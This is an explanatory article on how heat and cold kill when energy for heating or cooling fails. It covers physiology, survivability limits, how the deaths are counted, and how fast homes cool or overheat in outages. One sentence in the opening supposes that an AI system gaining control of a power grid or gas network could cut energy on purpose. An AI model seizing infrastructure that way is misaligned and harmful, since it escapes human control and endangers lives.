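# Deaths from heat and cold when energy for heating and cooling fails

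## How heat and cold kill, and how the deaths are counted

An energy cutoff is the loss of electricity, gas or piped heat to homes. Storms, fuel shortages and broken equipment cause cutoffs by accident. Armies have caused them on purpose, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that gained control of a power grid or gas network could in principle do the same. When the heating or air conditioning stops, indoor temperatures move towards the outdoor temperature, and some of the people inside die. The question is how many people die, who they are, how quickly they die and why.

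The cause of an energy cutoff may determine its length and season, but the body responds only to the conditions in the room. Heat stroke and freezing account for the smaller share of the deaths. More people die of heart attacks, strokes, kidney failure or pneumonia, usually on top of an illness they already had, and their death certificates often don't mention temperature. Much of the disagreement about death tolls stems from this omission.

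### How heat kills

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and must shed all of it to keep the core of the body (the brain, heart and other inner organs) near 37 °C. In a cool room, the heat flows easily from the skin to the air. This flow shrinks as the room warms and reverses once the air is hotter than the skin, at around 35 °C. Above that temperature, the body can shed heat only by evaporating sweat.

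The body first responds to heat by widening the blood vessels of the skin and sending more blood there, which carries heat outwards. The gut and kidneys get less blood, blood pressure tends to fall, and the heart beats faster to keep the widened vessels full. A healthy heart can sustain this for a long time, but one with narrowed arteries may run short of oxygen. This can cause a heart attack or a fatal disturbance of rhythm, sometimes when core temperature is only a degree or so above normal.

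Meanwhile, sweating drains water and salt from the body. The blood thickens and clots more easily, and the kidneys, already short of blood, begin to fail. This happens sooner in people who drink too little or cannot get to a tap.

If the body still gains more heat than it loses, the core temperature climbs. The body reacts before heat stroke begins. In *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) took blood from 114 healthy young adults in a hot chamber and found that white blood cell counts began to rise much faster at a core temperature of about 38 °C. Heat stroke is a dangerously high core temperature, usually above 40 °C, with failure of the brain and other organs. The person becomes confused, then unconscious. Inflammation and clotting spread through the body, and the organs fail one after another. In *A physiological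 approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) treat death as almost certain once the core temperature passes 43 °C. They also acknowledge that heat stroke causes only a fraction of heat deaths, and that cardiovascular collapse and kidney failure are the other common causes.

### How cold kills

When the skin gets cold, the blood vessels near its surface narrow. This saves heat, but it squeezes the same volume of blood into a smaller space, so blood pressure rises and the heart pumps against more resistance. The kidneys respond by passing more water, and some fluid seeps from the vessels into the tissues. The remaining blood is thicker, with more red cells, platelets and clotting proteins in every litre, so it clots more easily. A clot in an artery of the heart causes a heart attack, and a clot in the brain causes a stroke.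 A person sitting in a chilly kitchen can be at risk even while their core temperature stays at 37 °C.

Cold also harms the lungs. Cold air cools the lining of the nose and airways, which weakens its defence against viruses and slows the clearing of mucus. People also crowd into the one warm room and infect each other. In someone with chronic lung disease, the airways tighten as well, and a cold that would have been mild in a heated home can turn into pneumonia.

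Hypothermia, a core temperature below 35 °C, comes last. Shivering can raise the body's heat production several times over, but it needs muscle and fuel and can't continue indefinitely. At around 32 °C, shivering fades and the person becomes drowsy. Below about 28 °C, the heart may develop a fatal rhythm. Indoors, hypothermia tends to affect people who have fallen and cannot get up, or who are drunk, starved or very frail.

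### Which deaths come first, and who is at risk

Heat stroke can kill within hours, and most heart deaths from heat occur on the hot day or in the next few days. Kidney failure takes longer to kill, and some people who survive the initial heat stroke die in hospital weeks later.

Cold kills more slowly than heat. In *Winter mortality and its causes* (2002), the British physiologist William Keatinge reported that deaths from coronary thrombosis peak about two days after the worst of a cold spell, and respiratory deaths about twelve days after it. A two-day heating cutoff in early January can therefore still cause deaths in the middle of the month, after the heating is back on.

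Older people are more vulnerable to both heat and cold. *Heat Tolerance in Older Adults*, a systematic review, reports that they sweat less, that the blood vessels in their skin widen less, and that they feel heat less keenly. Feeling heat less may be as dangerous as the other two changes, because a person who does not feel hot does not open the window or drink. Older people also have less muscle to shiver with and less fat under the skin to keep them warm, and they may not notice a room getting colder.

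Older adults sweat measurably less than young adults. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* (Wolf, Cottle and colleagues, 2023) compared 51 young adults (average age 23) with 49 older ones (average age 71) at Pennsylvania State University. During light activity, the older group lost 77 to 92 grams of sweat per square metre of skin each hour, while the young group lost 122 to 202 grams.

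Some medicines could plausibly make heat illness more likely, but the evidence is thin. Tews, Abazia and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing and Mitigating the Effects of Medication on Heat-Related Illness*, reviewed 61 studies of people over 65. The drugs that came up most often were diuretics (which make the kidneys shed water), ACE inhibitors and ARBs (two families of blood-pressure drug), antipsychotics, and anticholinergics (which block the nerve signal for sweating and which doctors prescribe for bladder trouble, among other things). The review found only two randomised trials, one of blood-pressure drugs and one of low-dose aspirin, and neither drug made people less able to stand heat. In one observational study, people with mental illness had a 40% to 60% higher risk of heat illness whether or not they took medication, so the illness may explain part of what looks like an effect of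 the drug.

The review does indicate the size of the effect for anticholinergics. Australian researchers modelled the highest room temperature at which an electric fan is still worth using, and set it at 38 °C for healthy older adults and 37 °C for those who take these drugs. The difference is only one degree, but many older people take several medicines at once, and nobody has worked out how the effects add up.

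### How much heat a body can take

The usual measure of how far sweating can cool a body is the wet-bulb temperature, which is the temperature air reaches when water evaporates into it and cools it. A thermometer with a wet cloth around the bulb measures it. In saturated air it equals the ordinary temperature, while in desert air it can be more than twenty degrees lower.

Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, derived a limit on human heat tolerance from physics. Heat moves from the core to the skin only if the skin is cooler than the core, so in normal conditions the skin stays at 35 °C or below. An object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet it is or however strong the wind. At a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, the body therefore cannot lose the 100 watts of heat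 it produces. A 70 kg body needs about 245 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and 100 watts supplies 360 kilojoules an hour, so a body that lost no heat would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour and go from 37 °C to 43 °C in four hours.

Sherwood and Huber meant this as a generous upper limit, assuming a person who is naked, resting, in the shade, drenched with water and exposed to gale-force wind. They estimated that people could endure a peak of about 35 °C over six hours, but said the figure could be off by a degree or two. They also wrote that if people relied on air conditioning to cope with a much hotter climate, power failures would become life-threatening.

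Some later modellers think the limit for such an idealised person is higher, because the skin warms with the core and warmer skin can shed heat again. *HomoTherm* compares four models of human heat exchange. Only the model that fixes skin temperature at 35 °C gives the familiar wet-bulb limit of 35 °C; the other three put the limit above 37 °C. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, place 35 °C above the point where a person can no longer keep a healthy core temperature but below the point where the person cannot survive.

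Experiments on people give a lower estimate. Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) tested the limit in the Penn State chamber for *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*. The subjects came from a group of 25 healthy adults aged 18 to 34. Each swallowed a capsule that transmits core temperature, put on shorts and a T-shirt, and pedalled very gently to represent the effort of ordinary life at home. After half an hour, the researchers raised either the humidity or the temperature slightly every five minutes, until the subject's core temperature stopped holding steady and began to climb. The conditions at that moment are the critical limit. Above it, heat stress is "uncompensable", meaning the body gains heat faster than it can lose it.

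Every subject reached their limit below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. In humid air at 36 to 40 °C, the average limit was a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C. In hot, dry air it fell to between 25.8 and 27.8 °C, because sweat was already evaporating freely and the subjects could not sweat any faster, while the hot air kept adding heat. No single wet-bulb temperature is therefore the limit in all conditions.

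Wolf and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their older volunteers. During light activity at 36 °C, young adults could lose heat as fast as they gained it up to a relative humidity of about 67%, and older adults only up to about 54%. In the driest air, the limit was 43 °C for the older group and 49 °C for the young. Sitting still raised the older group's dry-air limit to 46 °C. Past the limit, core temperature rose by 0.6 to 0.7 °C an hour in both groups, about half the rate for a body that loses no heat. At that rate, a person would go from 37 to 40 °C in four to five hours.

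A critical limit marks the start of danger, and death comes later. Vanos and colleagues tried to calculate the conditions that cause death. They modelled heat exchange in younger women and women over 65, at rest in the shade, and looked for conditions that would raise core body temperature from 37 to 43 °C within six hours. The table gives the air temperature at which their model predicts death from heat stroke.

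| Relative humidity | Younger women | Women over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2 °C | 46.4 °C |
| 25% | 49.9 °C | 45.4 °C |
| 50% | 43.3 °C | 42.1 °C |
| 75% | 38.0 °C | 37.4 °C |
| 100% | 34.3 °C | 34.0 °C |

Age hardly matters in saturated air, because sweat cannot evaporate and producing more of it doesn't help. In dry air, the limit depends on the ability to sweat, and age lowers it by almost seven degrees. At 10% humidity, the older women's limit corresponds to a wet-bulb temperature of only 21.9 °C.

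A power cut may well last longer than the six-hour window, so it could kill at temperatures below the six-hour limit. *How hot is too hot for people?*, a review of heat-limit models, puts the point where heat balance fails at 39.5 °C for a healthy young adult doing very little indoors at 50% humidity. Vanos and colleagues put six-hour death at 43.3 °C for the same humidity. Between those two temperatures, a young person warms steadily but takes longer than six hours to die.

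*Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest experiments on how long people can withstand heat. Grist's *The world is heating up. How much can our bodies handle?* describes the setting, a steel chamber at the University of Ottawa heated to 42 °C. The researchers first raised the humidity to find the limit of each of 12 volunteers, which averaged a wet-bulb temperature of 32.3 °C. Each volunteer then returned for two sessions of up to nine hours in steady conditions, one slightly above the limit (33.7 °C) and one slightly below it (30.9 °C). Above the limit, core temperature rose continuously, and the team projected heat stroke within ten hours. Below it, core temperature still rose, but so much more slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than 24 hours.

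This supports the stepped method, although the conditions classed as safe were not fully safe. Over several days without relief, a room somewhat below the published limits might still be too hot. The projection assumes that nothing changes, however, whereas most rooms cool a little at night.

Wang, Xu and colleagues dispute the method in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*. They argue that the result depends on how long each step lasts, and tested 26 young adults at 42 °C to show this. Chamber sessions run by Xu and colleagues, from the same group, give the argument some support. Their volunteers did light office work at wet-bulb temperatures of 32 to 35 °C. The sessions lasted the full eight hours at 32 and 33 °C, and between 2.8 and eight hours at 34 and 35 °C. But the volunteers were in their twenties, and doctors had screened them for illness.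 They drank a salt solution on a schedule, had a meal and took short toilet breaks in a cool room, and the session ended if their core temperature reached 39 °C. The dispute concerns a degree or two of wet-bulb temperature for people who are unlikely to be among those who die.

Laboratory limits are a poor guide to the risk for people who are likely to die. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the European heat wave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 both killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C, which a young volunteer could have tolerated in a humid chamber. This is partly because the people most at risk can't safely take part in the experiments. Wolf and colleagues recruited older people without regard to medical history, but still had to exclude anyone for whom the test was unsafe. Chaseling, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal and Perceptual Responses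 of Older Adults With Fan Use*, went further and included 27 people with coronary disease among 58 older adults in hot chambers; fans and wetted skin made only small differences. The risk we most want to know is that of someone like a bedridden woman of 88 with heart failure, but no ethics committee would let researchers keep her in a hot room for four days and nights.

Chamber studies are also too small to measure the death rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hot flat kills one older person in a thousand each day through heart attacks. A trial that kept 50 older people in such a room for a day would have a 95% chance of recording no deaths, yet a city with 500,000 older residents in such flats would lose 500 of them a day. Chamber studies can still show the mechanism and the order in which people get into trouble.

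*Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* adds that a fixed threshold can also err in the opposite direction, because technology and buildings help people live in harsh climates. When energy is cut off, people lose much of that technology but still have the buildings.

### Cool rooms, survival times and the 18 °C guideline

Models of survival in the cold exist mainly to help rescuers decide how long to search. Peter Tikuisis, in *Predicting survival time for cold exposure* (1995), treated the body as a warm cylinder inside layers of fat, skin and clothing. In severe cold, the body loses heat faster than shivering can produce it, and the person cools steadily. If shivering can replace the lost heat, the person survives for as long as the shivering lasts. In the model, survival ends when the body's core temperature falls to 30 °C.

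Tikuisis calculated that a naked, healthy man of average build, sitting in almost still air, would survive for 1.8 hours at −30 °C, about four hours at −10 °C, nine hours at 0 °C and more than a day at 10 °C. With two thin layers of clothing and a light wind, he would survive for about 15 hours at −20 °C and more than a day at −10 °C. These figures are approximate, because Tikuisis had nothing better to calibrate the model on than data from people in cold water. Even so, a healthy adult with a coat and blankets in a flat at 5 °C is clearly in no danger of freezing to death for a long time. Deaths in such flats must have another explanation or involve people more vulnerable to cold.

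The explanation comes from experiments with milder cooling. In *Increases in platelet and red cell counts, blood viscosity, and arterial pressure* (Keatinge and colleagues, 1984), volunteers spent six hours lightly clothed in moving air at 24 °C. Their core temperature fell by only 0.4 °C, but their blood pressure rose from 126/69 to 138/87 and their blood became 21% more viscous. Little of the increase in viscosity occurred in the first hour, which suggests that a short chill is less harmful than one lasting several hours.

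Trials with older people show the same pattern, often more strongly. In *Effects of age on body temperature and blood pressure in cold environments* (Collins and colleagues, 1985), young and elderly men sat in rooms between 6 and 15 °C, and blood pressure rose more in the elderly men. Neild and colleagues (1994) cooled six older and six young people for two hours in moving air at 18 °C. In the older group, red cells and fibrinogen (the protein that forms clots) became more concentrated, without a matching rise in protein C, which restrains clotting.

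Warming a home can lower blood pressure. Saeki and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial in the homes of 359 older people in Japan and instructed half of them to heat the living room before getting up. Their rooms became about 2 °C warmer, and their systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, fell by about 4 points. A change this small in each person is meaningful across a population.

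This sort of evidence is behind the best-known number in the field, 18 °C, which the World Health Organization's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (2018) proposed as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in temperate and cold countries. The WHO made this a strong recommendation, rated the evidence as moderate in certainty, and added that the old, the very young and the chronically ill may need a higher temperature. The figure predates the evidence review, as a WHO meeting in the 1980s had already concluded that healthy people who sit still face no demonstrable risk between 18 and 24 °C.

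An indoor temperature of 18 °C is the lower end of a comfortable range in which experts saw no harm. It is a reasonable target for a landlord or housing inspector, but it isn't a threshold below which people start to die, and it can't be used to estimate how many more deaths to expect at 8 °C than at 14 °C. Few researchers have measured indoor temperature and deaths in the same homes, so almost every mortality estimate relies on outdoor weather.

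### Two ways of counting the dead

Counts of certified deaths and excess deaths can differ widely. Certified deaths are those that a doctor, coroner or agency has individually attributed to heat, cold or an outage. Excess deaths are those above the number expected for the place and time of year.

A town of 150,000 people normally has 60 deaths in the last two weeks of January. One year the gas and electricity fail for that fortnight and 90 people die, an excess of 30. The coroner, who looks at individual cases, attributes four deaths to hypothermia and two to carbon monoxide from a generator that a family ran indoors. The other 24 excess deaths are certified as heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or dementia. The 60 deaths that would have happened anyway are certified the same way, so no one can tell from the certificates which 24 were due to the outage.

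Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Certifying a death as heat-related requires evidence from the scene, such as a very hot room or a body temperature taken in time. Local practice also varies, and some coroners record heat as a contributing cause while others hardly ever do. A certified count is therefore close to a minimum. It is useful for its detail, since the records can show whether the dead lived alone, lived on the top floor or depended on an oxygen machine.

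The excess count includes the hidden deaths, but also any other extra deaths, such as those from influenza or icy roads. It also depends on how many deaths the analyst expected. An analyst who expects 66 rather than 60, because flu was already circulating, gets an excess of 24 instead of 30. The count also varies by chance. If the town averages 60 deaths a fortnight, about 95 fortnights in 100 will have between 45 and 75, so chance could explain an excess of 8 but not one of 30. In a village, where few people die in any fortnight, a cutoff could double the risk of death without visibly changing the figures.

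Different ways of counting deaths give different totals, and this has caused public argument. After the Texas power cuts of February 2021, outside estimates of excess deaths were hundreds higher than the state's certified count.

### Curves, relative risk and deaths brought forward

A single disaster gives only one death toll, so to compare the risk at many temperatures, epidemiologists collect years of daily death and weather records for a city. They use these to fit an exposure-response curve, which shows the risk of death at each outdoor temperature. The curve is usually a lopsided U. The population's death rate is lowest at the bottom of the U, called the minimum-mortality temperature, which tends to be higher in hot cities than in cold ones.

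Relative risk is the risk of death at one temperature divided by the risk at a reference temperature, usually the minimum-mortality temperature. Suppose a city has 100 deaths a day at its minimum-mortality temperature of 20 °C and 125 a day at 35 °C. The relative risk at 35 °C is 125 ÷ 100, or 1.25. Heat then accounts for (1.25 − 1) ÷ 1.25, or 20%, of the deaths on a 35 °C day, which is 25 of the 125.

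Because deaths lag behind the heat or cold that causes them, a good curve relating temperature to deaths adds up the effects of each day's temperature over the days that follow. A few days are enough to capture most heat deaths. For cold, researchers often track the effect for three weeks, since a shorter window would miss much of the mortality from pneumonia.

Vanos and colleagues observe that physiologists consistently find a strong effect of humidity, as the chamber results would suggest, while most epidemiological studies find little link between humidity and deaths. Nobody has fully explained the difference. One guess is that many heat deaths may result from strain on the heart well before sweating reaches its limits.

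A more serious limitation for studying cutoffs is that each curve describes people living in their own homes with their usual heating and cooling. A flat curve in a cold city means that its residents were warm indoors. It cannot show how the same outdoor temperature would affect them without heating.

Some of the dead would have died soon anyway. Bringing deaths forward by a short time is called mortality displacement, and it is followed by a period with fewer deaths than usual. Suppose the invented town expects 120 deaths in the four weeks after its cutoff but has only 110. Ten of the 30 excess deaths were then probably people in their last weeks of life, and the lasting increase in deaths is closer to 20. This is harder to calculate in winter than in summer, because late deaths from pneumonia occur in the same weeks and offset the drop. A small drop suggests that most of those who died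 had longer to live, and the drop in France after August 2003 was small.

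## How homes lose heating and cooling, and how fast they become dangerous

A power cut stops most home heating at once, including most gas heating. How fast the home then cools depends on the building and the weather. A draughty house in a hard frost can drop below 10 °C overnight, while a very well insulated one may take days to get that cold. In summer, homes gain heat instead, and a closed, sunny flat can become hotter than the street outside.

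### What stops working

A modern gas boiler needs electricity for its controls, igniter, exhaust fan and the pump that sends hot water to the radiators. A gas furnace, the usual North American equivalent, needs it for the blower that sends warm air through ducts. Oil and propane systems depend on electricity in the same way. Without power, all of these systems stop heating the house even if they still have fuel. Their electrical parts typically draw no more than a few hundred watts, so a small generator can keep the heating on for as long as fuel arrives. Electric heaters and heat pumps also stop when the grid fails, but running them on backup power takes kilowatts.

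A gas cutoff can last longer than a power cut because once the local pipes lose pressure, engineers have to close the valve at every home, refill the pipes and relight the appliances one by one. Households that plug in electric heaters in the meantime may overload the power lines.

Wood and coal stoves work without electricity, as do some older gas fires with a pilot flame. Urban Green Council's *Baby It’s Cold Inside* (2014), a study of blackouts in New York, notes that buildings a century ago went cold if their wood or coal ran out, but would not have lost heat all at once. Today one grid failure can cut off heating across a whole city.

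District heating is hot water or steam that a central plant pipes to many buildings. It has two weak points, the plant and the pumps inside each building. Utilitas, an Estonian heating company, tells customers in its *Recommendations in the event of a power outage* that its hot water keeps arriving during a power cut but stops circulating inside any building without backup power. The heating substation of a five-storey block with four stairwells uses only about 0.7 kW, less than a hairdryer, and a generator costing a few hundred euros can supply it. The city of Tallinn is paying for the sockets and switches needed to connect generators, but each apartment association must buy its own generator. A generator doesn't help if the plant itself fails, as has happened in Kyiv, where Russian strikes on power and heating plants have cut off heat to apartment blocks.

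Cold countries heat their homes in different ways, but in nearly all of these homes the main heating fails or stops circulating when the power goes out. In rough figures, gas heats a little under half of homes in the United States and electricity about two fifths, while most of the rest burn propane or oil. Canada also relies mainly on gas and electricity, with gas furnaces dominant in Alberta and Ontario and electric heaters in Quebec. In Germany, gas heats about half of homes and oil about a quarter. Norwegians heat mostly with electricity. District heating serves about half of Finland's population and is the norm in the apartment blocks of Ukraine, Russia and northern China.

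Housing statistics usually record only the main fuel, so it is harder to establish how many homes have a second source of heat. A Norwegian house with electric radiators and a wood stove counts as electric, although its owners could keep one room warm for weeks without power. Most city flats have no chimney, so their residents cannot use a wood stove. Some places have also given up heating that needed no grid. Since 2017, many villages around Beijing have replaced coal stoves with gas boilers or electric heating to reduce air pollution.

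Almost all cooling runs on electricity, so a power cut affects indoor temperatures most where air conditioning is common. About nine in ten American homes have some form of it, but the share with central air conditioning is 99% in Phoenix, 94% in Atlanta and 53% in Detroit, according to *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023). For Europe, *It could be more dangerous inside your house during a heat wave* (Nagy, 2026) gives a figure of one household in ten, an average that covers both hot southern cities and northern ones where almost nobody has air conditioning. In a power cut, the only cooling a household without air conditioning loses is its fans, but it also loses the refrigerator, the lift and sometimes the water.

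### How fast an unheated home cools

A home loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Let H be the heat it loses each hour for every degree of difference, in watts per degree. Let C be the heat stored in the walls, floors, furniture and air for every degree of warmth, in watt-hours per degree. Dividing C by H gives a number of hours, τ, which engineers call the thermal time constant. If the outdoor temperature stays at T_out and the home starts at T_0, the indoor temperature after t hours without heating is

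T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) · e^(−t/τ)

After τ hours, the home has lost about 63% of its temperature difference from outdoors. After twice as long, it has lost about 86%.

A hypothetical house that stores 10,000 watt-hours of heat per degree and loses 200 watts per degree has a time constant of 50 hours. Insulation and draught-proofing that cut the loss to 67 watts per degree would raise the time constant to 150 hours. A light, leaky house might have a time constant of only 20 hours. In the table, all three houses start at 20 °C and the outside temperature stays at −10 °C.

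| Time without heating | τ = 20 hours | τ = 50 hours | τ = 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.5 °C | 13.6 °C | 17.7 °C |
| 1 day | −1.0 °C | 8.6 °C | 15.6 °C |
| 2 days | −7.3 °C | 1.5 °C | 11.8 °C |
| 3 days | −9.2 °C | −2.9 °C | 8.6 °C |
| 7 days | −10.0 °C | −9.0 °C | −0.2 °C |

The equation also gives the time to reach a chosen temperature T: t = τ · ln[(T_0 − T_out) / (T − T_out)]. The 50-hour house falls below the WHO's 18 °C guideline in about three and a half hours and the 150-hour house in about ten. They reach freezing point after 55 and 165 hours. Insulation helps a great deal in a cutoff of two or three days because it slows cooling, but it gives much less protection in one of several weeks. Every unheated home eventually approaches the outdoor temperature, so the climate matters more than insulation over a long cutoff.

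Heat from people and sunshine keeps an unheated home warmer than the air outside. If they supply Q watts on average, the home settles at T_out + Q/H. Three resting adults give off about 300 watts in total, enough to keep the ordinary house 1.5 °C warmer and the insulated one 4.5 °C warmer. When a family stays in one room, the same heat warms a smaller space, so a crowded bedroom can stay several degrees warmer than the rest of an unheated flat.

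The temperature in a real home drops quickly at first and then more slowly than the equation predicts, because the air and furniture cool in the first hours while thick masonry releases its heat over days. Wind speeds up the cooling by driving cold air through gaps. A flat in the middle of a block normally has warm rooms on most sides, but when the entire block loses its heating, those rooms cool too.

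### Winter outages in simulated and real homes

Most of the evidence on indoor temperatures during outages comes from computer models of buildings, because researchers rarely have thermometers in place when the power fails. Urban Green Council's consultants modelled six types of New York home in the weather of 19 to 26 January 2013, an ordinary cold spell. A typical detached house cooled to 1.7 °C after three days and fell below freezing on the fourth. A typical high-rise flat was at 7 °C after three days and still getting colder. By the end of the week, the row house and the flats were between 0 and 6 °C.

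These results agree fairly well with the simple equation. Assuming a start at 21 °C and a steady −5 °C outdoors, they correspond to a time constant of about 53 hours for the house and 95 hours for the flat. The flat cooled more slowly because it had only one outside wall, whereas the house was exposed on four sides and leaky, with 2.8 air changes an hour. With better windows, nearly four times the wall insulation and a tenth of the leakage, the same house stayed above 15 °C for three days. All the improved buildings stayed above 12 °C for the week.

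In colder places, a house's age makes a large difference to how fast it cools. RMI's *Surviving the Next Polar Vortex*, an analysis by an American energy research group, compared how long five model houses in Duluth, Minnesota, took to fall below 4 °C. A 1950s house took eight hours, a 1980s house took 23, and a house built to the 2009 code took 45. A "net-zero ready" house took 61 hours, and a Passive House, a design with very thick insulation and almost no draughts, took 152. Under the cooling equation, the time to reach a given temperature is proportional to the time constant τ, so τ for the best of these houses is 19 times that of the worst.

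The widest comparison is *Enhancing Resilience in Buildings Through Energy Efficiency* (Franconi, Troup and colleagues, 2023), in which three US national laboratories simulated week-long outages in six cities during extreme local cold and heat. They used a measure that combines air temperature, humidity, radiant heat, air movement, activity and clothing into one equivalent temperature. A home counts as habitable until it has accumulated 120 degree-hours outside the range from 12 to 30 °C, which would take ten hours at 0 °C. The table shows how many days the median single-family house stayed habitable, with 7.0 meaning the whole week.

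| City | Cold, existing house | Cold, 2021 code | Cold, Passive House standard | Heat, existing house | Heat, 2021 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Detroit | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Portland, Oregon | 1.1 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Atlanta | 1.4 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Houston | 3.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

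In the northern cities, cold makes an unpowered house uninhabitable within about a day, while heat barely does so within a week. The gap is smaller in Atlanta and almost disappears in Houston. Cold acts faster in the north because a January night in Minneapolis can be 40 degrees colder than a comfortable room, while a very hot July afternoon is only ten or fifteen degrees warmer.

The habitability limit, however, comes from a green-building certificate, not from data on deaths. It treats a degree of cold and a degree of heat as equally harmful. Its lower bound of 12 °C is well below the temperatures at which older volunteers' blood pressure rose in experiments. The weather records end in 2020, before the Texas freeze of February 2021, so the estimate of nearly four days for an existing Houston house may be too optimistic.

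Finnish simulations show that even homes built to good standards can become dangerously cold when heating fails in a cold enough climate. Pulkkinen and Ramesh (2026), in *Passive resilience solutions and their impact on a cold climate building*, modelled houses and apartment blocks near Helsinki and in Sodankylä, north of the Arctic Circle. Better insulation lengthened the safe period, but every detached house was vulnerable and needed backup power or another source of heat. They also found that how quickly a home warms up again depends on the capacity of its heating system. A boiler or heat pump that only just keeps up with normal winter losses has little capacity left to reheat cold walls, so residents stay cold for some time after the energy returns.

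Another Finnish study, *Quantifying and Rating the Energy Resilience Performance of Buildings Integrated with Renewables*, examined power cuts in an old and a new building, both starting at 21.5 °C, in typical, warm and extremely cold years. Without solar panels or batteries, the old building dropped below 18 °C within one to five hours and the new one within three to eighteen. In the coldest case, the old building cooled by 3.5 °C in about the first hour, but by an average of only 0.38 °C an hour over the whole outage. A single time constant can't describe this fast initial drop and slower later cooling. An outage of one evening can therefore take a home below the 18 °C guideline, long before anyone inside is at risk of hypothermia.

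Accounts from real outages support this, though they include few measurements. *The Efficiency-Resilience Nexus Factsheet* describes a 2013 ice storm that cut power and heat for five days. Residents of efficient housing stayed comfortably at home, while temperatures in neighbouring communities fell quickly within 24 hours.

### Frozen pipes

Water pipes can freeze while the living room is still above freezing, because many run through outer walls, lofts and crawl spaces. Water expands as it freezes, and the pressure splits the pipe. The leak often appears only when the ice melts, so a home can flood on the day the heating comes back. If the burst pipe is part of the heating system, the heating cannot restart until a plumber repairs it, and a city with thousands of burst systems will not have enough plumbers. A three-day cutoff can then leave some households without heat for weeks. Draining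 the pipes in time prevents most of this damage but leaves residents without running water.

Burst pipes are hard to include in a building model because they depend on construction and upkeep. Franconi and colleagues took their damage estimates from a federal risk database instead and concluded that it understated the losses. In Texas, insurers paid $5.7 billion for homes and businesses after the 2021 winter storm, yet the database listed no expected annual loss from extreme cold for the Houston area.

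### Why a home can get hotter than the air outside

The same arithmetic applies to overheating. Sunshine through large windows might bring the invented house an average of 1,000 watts over a summer day and night. With the windows shut, the house would settle at an average of 5 °C above the outdoor temperature if it loses 200 watts per degree, and 15 °C above if insulation cuts that loss to 67 watts per degree. Insulation slows the flow of heat into a shaded home, but it also slows the escape of heat that sunshine brings in.

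Opening the windows lets heat escape much faster. If the house holds 250 cubic metres of air and a breeze replaces it ten times an hour, the breeze carries away about 800 watts more for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and even the insulated house ends up only about 1 °C warmer than outdoors. But open windows can't make a room cooler than the air that comes in, so residents do best to shut them on a hot afternoon and open them at night. On a still night, though, little air moves, and some people keep ground-floor windows locked for fear of burglars.

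Urban Green Council modelled New York homes through the first week of July 2012, when outdoor temperatures passed 32 °C on four days. Glass made up 70% of the outside wall in one high-rise flat and 30% in the brick flats. The glass flat reached almost 32 °C on the first day, passed 35 °C on the fourth and peaked above 38 °C. The brick homes warmed more slowly but still ended the week above 29 °C. With shades, better glass and more insulation, the brick homes stayed at or below 29 °C, but a detached house still passed 32 °C. The modelled flats faced south, so people on the north side of the same buildings would have been cooler.

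In *Heat exposure during a power outage*, Rajput, Augenbroe and colleagues (2021) simulated houses and flats in Phoenix during a five-day blackout in a severe heat wave to see which rooms are safest. In detached houses, sun through the windows heated the living rooms above the outdoor temperature. The simulation then had the windows fully open, so the rooms followed the outdoor temperature. Basements stayed coolest. North-facing ground-floor flats also stayed fairly cool because they got little sun and had cool soil under the floor. Top-floor corner flats, which get sun on two walls and the roof, were hotter than the ground-floor flats but cooler than the detached houses.

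Heavy brick or concrete walls kept the living space up to 4 °C cooler than light walls did, but only if the attic was insulated. Under an uninsulated roof, so much heat came through the ceiling that the walls made no difference. Single-storey houses were the hottest homes in the simulation, but they were also the only ones that Rajput and colleagues modelled without attic insulation, to represent old and run-down housing. The lack of insulation may therefore explain their ranking as much as the number of storeys does.

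Basements were a reasonable shelter from heat in a five-day simulation. They could be a poorer one after a month of heat, because the soil under a house slowly warms and the basement's temperature begins to follow the weather outside.

Older homes sometimes handle heat better than newer ones. In the foreword to the study by Franconi and colleagues, the building specialist Alex Wilson recalls that this was often true on the Gulf Coast during the long outage after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Builders who had no air conditioning to rely on gave the older homes shady porches and a layout that drew breezes through the rooms. A newer house with small openings and no shade depends far more on its air conditioner.

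A thermostat reading can understate the danger in a hot home, because hot walls, ceilings and windows also radiate heat onto the body. Nagy describes underinsulated homes that feel hotter than 32 °C when the thermostat reads 24 °C. The thermostat also measures the temperature in only one room, which may be a floor below the bedroom where someone is trying to sleep.

### How hot homes get in a summer blackout

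The best-known estimates come from *Compound Climate and Infrastructure Events*, which the urban planner Brian Stone and colleagues published in 2021. They combined a regional weather model with a building model to estimate indoor conditions for 2.8 million people in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix during a simultaneous heat wave and blackout. Depending on the city, between 68% and 100% of residents would face a raised risk of heat exhaustion or heat stroke.

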